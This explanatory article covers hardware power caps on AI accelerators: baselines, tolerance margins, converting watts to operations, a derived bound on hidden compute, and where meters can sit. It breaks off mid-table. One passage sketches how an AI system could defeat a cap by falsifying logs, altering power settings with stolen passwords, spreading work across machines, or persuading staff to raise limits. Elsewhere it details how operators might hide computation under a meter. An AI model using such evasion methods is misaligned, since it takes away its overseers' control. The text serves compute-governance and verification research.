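# Hardware Power Caps on AI Compute: Baselines, Tolerance Margins and Cut-Offs

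## What a hardware power cap is and what it is for

A hardware power cap is a proposed control on the computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A meter measures the electricity a chip draws, a controller compares the reading with a record of the chip's normal draw, and a switch cuts or reduces the power when the reading exceeds that record by more than an agreed amount. Computation takes energy, so a chip that does much more work than its owner admits to will tend to draw more electricity. Data centre engineers already meter and limit power for billing and cooling. Researchers in AI governance want to use similar equipment to enforce laws and treaties, but so far they have mostly produced proposals.

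The chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI requires. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the chip stores as digits plus an exponent. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The same accelerators can do both training and inference.

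Joules measure energy, and watts measure how fast a machine uses it. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 2.52 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours, the unit used on electricity bills. Ansari's survey of twenty possible control mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), puts the energy used to train BLOOM, a large language model, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 210 of these chips would draw.

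### One accelerator, from baseline to restart

In an example with invented figures, an operator, the party that runs the machine, installs a single accelerator in a data centre. A verifier, an outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to the limit, watches while the chip runs a set of approved programs. The heaviest program holds the chip at 700 watts. This record of normal power draw is the baseline. The two parties then agree on a tolerance margin, the amount by which a reading may exceed the baseline before the cap acts. They choose 10 percent, which sets the limit at 770 watts, and agree to average the readings over ten seconds because a chip's power draw fluctuates.

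For weeks the averages stay between 600 and 720 watts and nothing happens. Then one night the ten-second average reaches 810. The controller compares that with 770 and opens the switch, the chip loses power, and the operator loses whatever the chip had computed since the last saved copy. (A gentler design would slow the chip until its draw fell back under the line, which engineers call power capping.)

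The meter cannot show why the power draw rose, so people have to investigate. The operator may have run undeclared work, meaning computation it had not told the verifier about. Alternatively, a new version of an approved program may keep more of the chip busy than the old one did, or the meter may have drifted. In these last two cases the cut-off was a false trip, which is fixed by setting a new baseline for the program or recalibrating the meter. Once the verifier is satisfied, it authorises a restart and metering resumes.

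If the approved work in this example draws only 600 watts on an ordinary day, the operator could add 170 watts of undeclared work without exceeding the limit. The hidden-compute bound, written β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, expressed as a share of the machine's capacity for declared work.

Cutting the power takes seconds and has to work even when the network is down, while the review can take days. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents after their release, divides the work in the same way. An authority outside the data centre signs a licence for a fixed period and amount of computation, and a local mechanism meters use and enforces the limit without contacting anyone. The proposal limits operations, running time or similar quantities rather than watts. It also leaves people to judge, away from the device,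 whether any harm occurred.

### Why governments regulate computation

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to regulate because anyone with access can copy them in moments, but accelerators are physical objects that sit in large buildings and need a great deal of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons to regulate AI through computing power. Frontier models need enormous amounts of it, inspectors can detect and count it, suppliers can withhold it, and few firms control it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Rules on these chips would also leave most other computers unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of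 2023.

A power cap is a blunt control because a machine's power draw shows how much it is doing but very little about what the work is for. As Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Two legal thresholds have used computation in this way. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The presumption brings extra duties, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. An accelerator sustaining 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand of them would need less than twelve days. The Commission's enforcement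 powers over such models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The US threshold was ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies with very large clusters, defined partly by a speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. At the round figure above, such a cluster would hold 100,000 accelerators, and the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

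Neither law measured electricity, and both relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK. In its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats checking declared and undeclared training runs as an unresolved difficulty. A power meter could help, though it does not count operations, which is what the EU threshold is based on. That threshold applies to the total number of operations, while a power cap limits how fast a cluster uses energy. A cluster that stays below its cap will still reach 10^25 operations if it runs for long enough, so a verifier who cares about totals needs a record of energy use as well as a cut-off.

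There is also a dispute about whether computation is a good proxy for danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. Ansari lists several ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, and a finished model can perform better if it does more computation per answer. Part of this criticism does not apply to a power cap, because a cap limits inference as much as training. But a cap would not stop a small, efficient model that does harm while drawing very little power.

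### Whom the cap is supposed to stop

How strong a cap must be depends on who will try to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore separates minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Sorting by purpose is more useful for power caps, because the purpose determines who the opponent is and whose side the operator is on.

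The most familiar purpose of a power cap is to enforce a country's rules on its own companies. The cap has to work against a firm that wants to save money or get ahead of a rival, and that a regulator can fine, prosecute or order to hand over records. Ansari expects such firms to attack software more than hardware, by altering firmware (the low-level code inside a device), disguising their workloads or exploiting mistakes in how a licence is checked. In principle, signed firmware and other existing defences can deal with most of these attacks. A firm in this position would probably rather bargain for a generous baseline than physically bypass the meter. Ansari does not place power monitoring among the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation, which makes sense because a regulator can often get chip-hours and power draw from a cloud provider's ordinary records. A cap would add a way to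 stop a firm before legal action takes effect.

When a power cap is used between states, the opponent owns the building that houses the chips and may have influence over the factory that made them. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", one that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Such a state has serious resources, and its laboratories can edit the circuits of an individual chip, although Ansari thinks it implausible that they would do so for thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would spread through a whole production run. He proposes tamper evidence as the standard, meaning that the design makes interference detectable even where nobody can prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on a similar principle when it inspects nuclear sites.

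Power measurement has a clearer role in agreements between states than in domestic regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance, one of which uses sensors such as power meters. The verifier estimates from the readings how much computation a data centre performed, then checks whether the declared work adds up to that total. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that could be added to existing machines and could authenticate their readings remotely, but would not reveal the content of the computation. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks of any kind could work between rival states. Estimates given to the Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

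A government would also accept a meter that reports power use much more readily than a switch that lets a foreign government cut the power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An automatic cut-off fits badly with that advice unless the parties agree on the baseline and margin beforehand and treat the cut-off as already approved.

The remaining purpose is to limit an AI system that may itself work against its operators. O'Gara and colleagues list loss of control over AI as a risk separate from criminal misuse and military use, yet the threat models in this literature mostly concern people. Ansari's has three tiers (commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states) and does not include the software on the monitored machine. When that software is the threat, the operator and the verifier both want the cap to hold. The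 AI system cannot open a server cabinet, but it may have the operator's passwords. With those it could change a power setting in software, falsify a log, spread its work over many machines so that each stays below the cap, or talk an employee into raising the limit. A tamper-evident seal on the meter therefore matters less than keeping the meter and the switch out of reach of any program on the machine. A restart should also require a person to do something physical. A limit set in driver software might satisfy a domestic regulator with good access to records, but it would give almost no protection against such an AI system.

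### How the idea developed

Shavit's March 2023 paper is a reasonable starting point, though it proposes no power cap or switch. Under its proposal, chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later sample the chips and check those copies against the developer's training records, while governments tracked chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. The proposal is based on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which also has to separate peaceful from military uses of the same equipment. Shavit's system would detect violations some time after they happened.

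Reports published in 2024 added ways to stop or slow a chip. CNAS described a security module that would block an accelerator from operating unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were current. A RAND report, in Ansari's summary, considered a scheme in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. In August, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a design that puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor what goes in and out.

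In 2025 the proposals became more specific about limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), whose subtitle calls it a plan for a "pause button", used the flexible-guarantee design to show how hardware could enforce a hard ceiling on computation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objected that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other people's work on the same system, and argued for slowing chips by degrees instead.

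A hardware power cap measures power and uses the reading to decide when to stop a chip. Most of the designs in this history that can stop a chip do so by counting operations or checking a licence, while the proposals that measure power report the reading to an inspector. Combining power measurement with a way to stop the chip has been studied less than either one alone.

### Which parts exist

Ansari graded each mechanism on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-point measure of how close an invention is to practical use. "Currently deployable" corresponds to levels 7 to 9, "near-term" to 4 to 6, "requires R&D" to 2 and 3, and "speculative" to 1. He did not grade a power cap itself, but his list includes mechanisms that closely resemble most of its parts.

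| Function | Closest mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power | Power consumption monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting operations | On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D |
| Proving that firmware and readings are genuine | Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against states |
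| Stopping the chip | Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Checking the site in person | Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

"Coarse" is an important qualifier in the top row. A facility's meter can show that a large cluster is under heavy load, but without other signals it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari also found no published study that measures how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm. Monitoring can tolerate this uncertainty because an inspector can go and check what the cluster is running. An automatic switch would act on the reading alone, so a good rating for monitoring does not carry over to automatic enforcement.

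The lower ratings reflect a lack of working hardware. When Ansari wrote, nobody had built the flexible-guarantee design or the embedded off-switch, let alone tested either against physical attack. Three months later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. No deployed governance system combines a recorded baseline, a trustworthy meter and a cut-off. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the open literature, as Ansari acknowledges, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

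CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside the chip. According to Ansari, who cites the same report for both figures, it would take a further four years for the new features to be in wide enough use. A cap that used external meters and ordinary power switches could be ready sooner because it would not need new chips, but its weakness is that the operator's staff could reach all of its parts.

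## Deciding what to limit: how watts relate to computation

An outside meter can measure the electricity a chip draws, but the laws and treaties that a power cap would serve are about computation. A designer therefore has to decide whether watts are the right thing to limit and, if so, how much computation a given number of watts allows. Researchers have calculated this conversion for one GPU model, assuming the operator is dishonest. In their worst case, a power reading alone cannot rule out undeclared work exceeding the machine's entire capacity for declared work.

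### Five things a cap could limit

The same meter can measure both power and total energy, so a controller could cut a machine off when its average draw passes 770 watts or when it has used up a monthly allowance of kilowatt-hours. Neither measurement depends on data from the chip.

Counting operations would be closer to what the law requires. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 accelerators already contain counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic on the links between chips. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested how well such counters measure utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it actually reaches. They took the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were busy and scaled it by the clock speed. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is nearly all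 of the arithmetic in AI. The engineers ran 500 test multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. After a correction for padding, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure in at least 95 percent of cases.

The counters also revealed mistakes in the operators' software. For one training job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 percent utilisation, while the counters showed about 26 percent, because the software had overstated its operations roughly threefold. A regulator who relies on self-reported totals should expect errors of this size even from honest companies, at least when they use unusual model designs.

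Converting a count of busy cycles into a count of operations requires knowing the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. At peak speed, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do four times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A more serious problem is that the counters are hard to trust, because chip designers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest of three metering designs against an adversary. Purpose-built counters would be harder to defeat, and one design would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, but they require new chips.

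Memory traffic is a poor substitute for either, because the same arithmetic can need very different amounts of it, depending on how often a program reuses data it has already fetched. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) rewrote a matrix multiplication for NVIDIA's B200 so that it loaded one of its inputs about half as often while doing the same arithmetic. A better programmer could therefore get more computation under the same limit on memory traffic.

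Limits on traffic between chips are meant instead to stop large training runs while leaving inference alone. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a fixed group of chips, or pod, has fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough, since developers usually spread training over thousands. The links between pods would still have to carry the text going in and out of a model. A physical switch could open a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours to load a new model into memory.

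A power cap cannot separate training from inference the way a link limit can. But a link limit does not restrict how much computation happens inside a pod, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that it may lose its effect as developers get better at training over slow connections. Developers could also split a run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit. The revoked US executive order's rule for large clusters combined a networking threshold of 100 gigabits per second with a threshold for computing speed. A treaty could likewise combine a link limit with a power cap.

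The advantage of limiting watts is that a verifier can measure them by adding a meter to existing machines, without trusting anything the operator's chips report. The drawback is that the reading is only loosely related to the computation.

### A rate and a total

A power cap limits how fast a cluster computes, so it can only delay when the cluster reaches the EU's total of 10^25 operations. If a company has 1,000 accelerators, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 4×10^17 a second and reach that total after 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

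The assumed speed is about 40 percent of an H100's peak, which is 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35 to 50 percent healthy for training, but the internal clusters they reviewed averaged about 20 percent. At 20 percent, the same 1,000 chips would take about 585 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies estimate their total in much the same way:

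C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent, and every operation counts equally whatever its precision. A cap affects only the product of N, H and U, so someone would still have to keep track of L to apply the law.

An energy allowance also accounts for time, but it would not exactly match the total computation counted under the law. The European Commission lets companies leave out evaluations of a finished model, failed experiments whose results they discard, and calculations that a program repeats to save memory, all of which use electricity. An energy record is therefore better evidence that a cluster could not have crossed a threshold than that it did.

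### From transistors to a power reading

To convert watts into operations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start with the standard formula for the power of a digital chip:

P = αCV²f + P_static

A chip computes by switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, and each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. In this formula, C is the total capacitance (in the Commission's formula, C is computation), α is the fraction of it that switches in a given clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. P_static is the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing.

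If the chip completes N operations in each cycle, where N no longer means the number of chips, its operation rate is F = Nf. Replacing f with F/N and adding the rest of the machine's idle draw gives the model on which the remaining calculations rest:

P = rF + P₀, where r = α(C/N)V²

Here r is the energy in joules that one more operation uses, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, which includes transistor leakage, cooling, and moving data in and out of the machine. As a hypothetical example, a chip that uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and does 150 trillion operations a second uses 225 watts for computing. An overhead of 80 watts brings the reading to 305 watts. The verifier sees only the total, which many other combinations of r, F and P₀ would also produce.

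The uncertainty is large even when the verifier knows the number format. On NVIDIA's A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation in fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI training. At those rates, a chip drawing 200 watts performs between 91 and 182 trillion operations a second. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take between roughly 3,060 and 6,080 megawatt-hours on such chips, so an inspector with a perfect electricity record could still misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

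### What changes the energy per operation

The same researchers multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on a single A100. The matrix size alone determines the number of operations, about 17 billion per multiplication, so they could calculate the energy used per operation. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six patterns of input values and two places to keep the data. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a ratio of nearly 25.

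Number format had the largest effect on energy per operation. With everything else held fixed, fp32 (32-bit floating point) used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as int8 (8-bit whole numbers). Wider numbers need more circuitry for each multiplication, and the chip completes fewer multiplications per cycle.

The values of the numbers changed the energy used by a factor of 1.88. A circuit that keeps receiving the same bits hardly switches, so multiplying zeros takes little energy, while varied data flips many bits at every step. Other laboratories have found the same effect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises a measurement in which Bhalachandra and colleagues ran one large matrix multiplication on an A100 with fixed values and then with random ones. With random values, the multiplication drew 67 percent more power and ran about 4 percent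 slower. Two programs with identical operation counts can therefore give very different power readings because of their data, which a verifier may have no right to see.

Where the data sits made only a 4 percent difference in this test, because a large matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Reading main memory takes around a hundred times as much energy as reading memory on the chip, so a program that fetches more and calculates less should show a wider range. Even in matrix multiplication, Liu and colleagues attributed 17.9 percent of a standard program's energy on a B200 to moving data.

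The remaining factor is voltage, which makes energy per operation depend on clock speed even though clock frequency cancels out of the formula for r. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the voltage squared. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on the machine they used, so they assumed that voltage varies by about 10 percent either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of roughly 1.5 across that range. Liu and colleagues found that on recent chips the voltage changes little at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the top speed. *Pagoda* (2025) found that small accelerators for use outside data centres used the least energy per operation at a medium clock speed of 0.7 gigahertz. A cap that slows a chip from its top speed may therefore cut its computation by a smaller proportion than its power.

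These effects cause errors even when nobody is hiding anything. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption that every operation uses the same energy on a B200 and found that it mispredicted the energy of ordinary AI programs by 5.9 percent on average and 25 percent at worst. Their own model, which tracks voltage and data movement, cut the average error to 0.69 percent, but it needs event counts from inside the chip, which a suspicious verifier cannot trust. They also rewrote a program to run about 5 percent faster than NVIDIA's best software on the same chip at the same 1,000 watts, a gain that a power meter would not detect.

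### Deriving the hidden-compute bound

The hidden-compute bound, β, quantifies how much all of this helps a dishonest operator. In a November 2026 preprint by Kimpson and colleagues, the operator controls the machine's workload, data, number formats, clock and idle state. The verifier has a power meter and a declaration of how many operations the operator ran.

The study makes two assumptions in the verifier's favour. The first is that the meter is accurate and the operator cannot forge its readings. The second is that the declared work took place, which some other method has to confirm. For the main result, that method must also confirm the number format. The second assumption is hard to meet. Existing methods include repeating the work and checking a cryptographic proof that it ran, but the study cites an attack in which a "hollow" model that does almost no computation passes one kind of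 proof.

Energy limits how much work the operator can hide. The verifier knows the number of declared operations but not how much energy each one used. An honest run might have used 2.19 picojoules per operation with the overhead at its highest, so any reading up to that total could come from an honest run. If the declared work actually used 1.10 picojoules per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, the rest of that total might have powered hidden operations. Dividing this remaining energy by the least energy a hidden operation could use gives the most work the operator could have hidden.

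To find the energy used by each extra operation, the researchers ran a fixed amount of fp16 work in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of extra work, and measured how much the energy use rose. An extra int8 operation took 0.53 picojoules, and they adopted 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Both figures are below the 0.786 picojoules for the most efficient case in the earlier test, because that figure includes a share of the power that the chip would have drawn anyway. At 0.53 picojoules each, 200 spare watts would power about 377 trillion operations a second.

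Let h be the share of the machine's fp16 capacity that the declared work takes up. As a share of the same capacity, the most hidden work that the energy allows is

energy limit = sh + b

The slope s is the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation divided by the energy per hidden operation, (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14. It multiplies h because more declared work can conceal more hidden work. The constant b comes from the uncertainty in the overhead, which the researchers put at 41.2 watts after measuring the idle card in several states. An A100's peak fp16 speed is 312 trillion operations a second, and at 0.51 picojoules each, that many hidden operations would draw 159 watts. So b = 41.2/159 = 0.26.

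Hidden work also has to fit on the machine. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. The symbol γ is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. An A100 can do 624 trillion int8 operations a second, twice its fp16 speed, so γ = 2 and

capacity limit = γ(1 − h)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, which means that the operator's best choice is the point where they are equal:

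sh + b = γ(1 − h), which gives h = (γ − b)/(s + γ)

Putting this value of h back into the capacity limit gives the worst case, β*:

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The corresponding h is 0.42, meaning that the machine spends 42 percent of its time on declared work. Int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16, so in the remaining 58 percent the machine could run 1.16 times as many int8 operations as it could run fp16 operations in the whole period. β can exceed 1 because it measures hidden operations against the machine's capacity in the declared format, and the hidden operations may use a faster one. On one A100, the bound is about 362 trillion int8 operations a second.

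Whether int8 work matters depends on what the verifier is worried about. The revoked US order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. Kimpson and colleagues do not consider int8 a workable format for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work has to be in fp16, γ falls to 1, each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules, and the bound drops to 0.66, which is the more relevant figure for secret training. Developers often compress models to 8 bits for inference, so 1.16 is the safer bound for secret inference.

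The bound assumes the operator can combine the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, which may be impossible on a real machine. Tests on another A100 demonstrated hidden work of at least 0.41, so the worst case under the study's conditions lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 would be a problem for a cap that relies on power alone.

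A cap with one fixed limit would do worse than these figures suggest. In the calculation, the verifier's alarm level rises and falls with the amount of declared work. A fixed limit, set at the draw of a program that keeps the chip fully busy, stays the same regardless of how much work the operator declared. An otherwise idle machine could then spend all its time on undeclared int8 work and stay under the limit, and the bound would be 2, the full value of γ. To lower the bound to 1.16, the controller has to know how much work the operator declared for each period and adjust its limit to match.

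### What extra checks could achieve

The verifier can lower the bound by finding out more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time, so each row of the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| Added condition | What it changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, with the declared work and its number format confirmed | Starting point | 1.16 |
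| Verifier repeats the declared work, knowing the clock speed and where the data sat | Uncertainty about declared work falls from 1.09 to about 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads tested | Lowest price of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip is in use throughout | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

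Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own machines would show how much energy it uses with the real data, so the operator could no longer pass off data that takes little energy to process as data that takes a lot. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. The researchers assumed an allowance of 0.05 picojoules, based on differences of 2 to 3 percent between cards of the same model. In the formula, this reduces s to about 0.10. If the verifier's chips came from a different manufacturer and the gap were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

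No verifier can meet this condition today. Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the monitored chip used, because the voltage depends on it. Otherwise, the operator could have run the declared work at a lower-power setting, and the bound stays at about 1, hardly better than checking the number format alone. A chip could report its own clock speed in a form that the verifier can authenticate, the data centre could lock all its chips to an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these methods is ready for use, and every figure below 1.16 in the table depends on having one of them.

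The drop to 0.071 has a different weakness. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per extra operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value, so the researchers also measured a useful computation. They took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted most of its arithmetic to int8 and ran it on real text in two configurations. An extra operation used 2.54 picojoules in one and 3.21 in the other. At the lower figure (2.53 after allowing for statistical error), each spare joule can power only a fifth as many hidden operations.

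The verifier cannot check this assumption about the operator. Other useful programs might use less energy per operation, and an operator who knew the rule would have a reason to look for them. The researchers do not claim that 2.53 picojoules is a minimum for useful work in general. A treaty negotiator should probably take 0.34 as the target for better instruments, and rely on 0.071 only with independent evidence of how much energy the hidden work would use.

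The final step to 0.059 is easier to defend. A chip that is busy for the whole period cannot have the low overhead of one that has just been switched on, so the verifier can exclude that case. About 70 percent of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted instrument that measured the overhead directly would lower the bound to 0.030, if all the other conditions held.

### How far the A100 results carry

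All of these numbers come from one GPU model, with one driver, in one computing cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but the values will differ. Newer chips also offer smaller number formats, which raises γ. On a Blackwell chip, γ would be 4 between 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. If the A100's values of s and b carried over unchanged, which is unlikely, the bound would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56.

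The readings came from the energy counter inside the A100, although the proposal is for a meter outside it. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on this chip, so the researchers used the 5 percent tolerance documented for much older models. An external meter would have its own errors. It would also measure power conversion losses and the power drawn by cooling equipment, which would make the overhead more uncertain and increase β.

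Clock speed is a more awkward gap because the study assumes the operator controls it, but the experiments could not vary it. During the main test the clock stayed within about 3 percent of one value. An operator with that control could vary the energy used for the declared work more widely, and could perhaps do hidden work with less energy. The figure of 1.16 may therefore be too low for such an operator, even though it is deliberately pessimistic in combining three worst cases.

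In one respect, the calculation understates what a verifier can infer, because it uses only the total energy over a period and ignores how power varied within it. Real chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily, so a detailed trace should rule out some of the possibilities consistent with the total. It may also help identify the kind of work.

No result yet covers a whole facility, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the bound to one. Thousands of chips may share power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them and which formats to run where. Multiplying the figure for one A100 by the number of chips in a data centre would not give a reliable answer.

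## Placing the meter and recording the baseline

A power cap needs an accurate meter whose readings the operator cannot forge, and the cap's designer has to decide where to put the meter. A meter next to a chip measures little besides that chip's power, but a large data centre would need thousands of them. A single meter on the building's supply is easier to guard, but it also measures the power used for cooling. Once the meter is in place, the verifier records the machine's normal power draw as the baseline, and any error in the baseline affects every later comparison.

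### Five places to measure

NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs measure their own power. The current passes through a shunt resistor, which has a small known resistance, and a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across it. Engineers often call this on-chip measurement, although the parts sit on the card's circuit board. Software gets the readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that uses NVML.

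Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these readings on more than 70 GPUs and checked about 20 against an external meter. The error grew with the load and was usually within about 5 percent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt accelerator, rather than within the 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation. *PACER* (2026) puts newer GPUs at up to 1,400 watts, where a 5 percent error would be 70 watts. The errors followed no pattern by model or manufacturer, probably because each resistor differs slightly from its nominal value. On any one card, though, the reading rose almost exactly in proportion to the true power, so a verifier could measure that card's error once and correct for it.

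Timing causes larger errors. New readings arrive about every 100 milliseconds, but on the A100 each one averages only the last 25 and leaves out the other 75. The H100 has the same gap in its "instant" setting. When Yang and colleagues ran one short program repeatedly on an A100, the reported draw ranged from 80 to 200 watts. They found no way to synchronise a program with the sensor, which makes it harder to hide work in the gaps deliberately. Chance alignment can still spoil a short measurement, however. Across nine common programs, measuring a single run gave an average energy error of 39 percent. Repeating each program for longer, shifting its timing with short pauses and discarding the start of the measurement reduced the error to about 5 percent.

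*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses a cumulative energy counter because it avoids some problems with short readings. Subtracting two counter readings taken ten seconds apart and dividing by ten gives the average power. However, Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not document whether the counter has the same gaps as the power readings.

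The next place to measure is the cable that supplies the card. The external meter in the Oxford tests sat between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second. Its specified errors are up to 0.1 volts and 0.5 amps. On a 12-volt supply, the worst-case error in measured power is about 2 percent at 600 watts but 11 percent at 60 watts, so an external meter is not necessarily more accurate than the card's own sensor. A card in an expansion slot can also draw up to 75 watts through the slot, more than the 70-watt margin in the 700-watt baseline example. The researchers added a connector to capture this power but still missed up to 10 watts on one supply line. Many large training servers use accelerator modules that plug into a shared circuit board and have no separate cable, so the manufacturer would have to build the meter into the board.

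A power cap needs a sensor that measures steady current as well as changes in current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up changing current, around the supply wires of one H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. Sampling this fast helps identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but the probe does not respond to steady current. If the chip doubled its constant draw, the probe would register only the moment of change.

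A meter at the server's power inlet measures the combined draw of the accelerators, processors, memory and fans, including power-conversion losses. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter took a reading every 100 milliseconds, with an error of 0.07 percent plus 0.04 percent of its measuring range. Some supercomputers have built-in server meters. *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, a guide for supercomputer users, describes one such system from Atos that samples a whole server 1,000 times a second with an uncertainty of 2 percent. On a hypothetical 8,000-watt server with eight accelerators, that would be 160 watts, which is small compared with the accelerators' combined draw but large enough to hide a substantial change in one of them.

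A rack meter covers several servers and their network equipment, while a building meter also covers everything else in the building. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) draws the site boundary where mains power enters, which includes cooling, electrical distribution and backup power. For one small site, the paper estimates 54.5 kilowatts for the computing equipment and about 68 kilowatts for the whole site. The difference would power 19 accelerators at 700 watts each. In a 10-megawatt building, a meter error of 1 percent would equal the draw of about 143 such accelerators.

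| Position | Sampling | Accuracy | What else it measures | Cost and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
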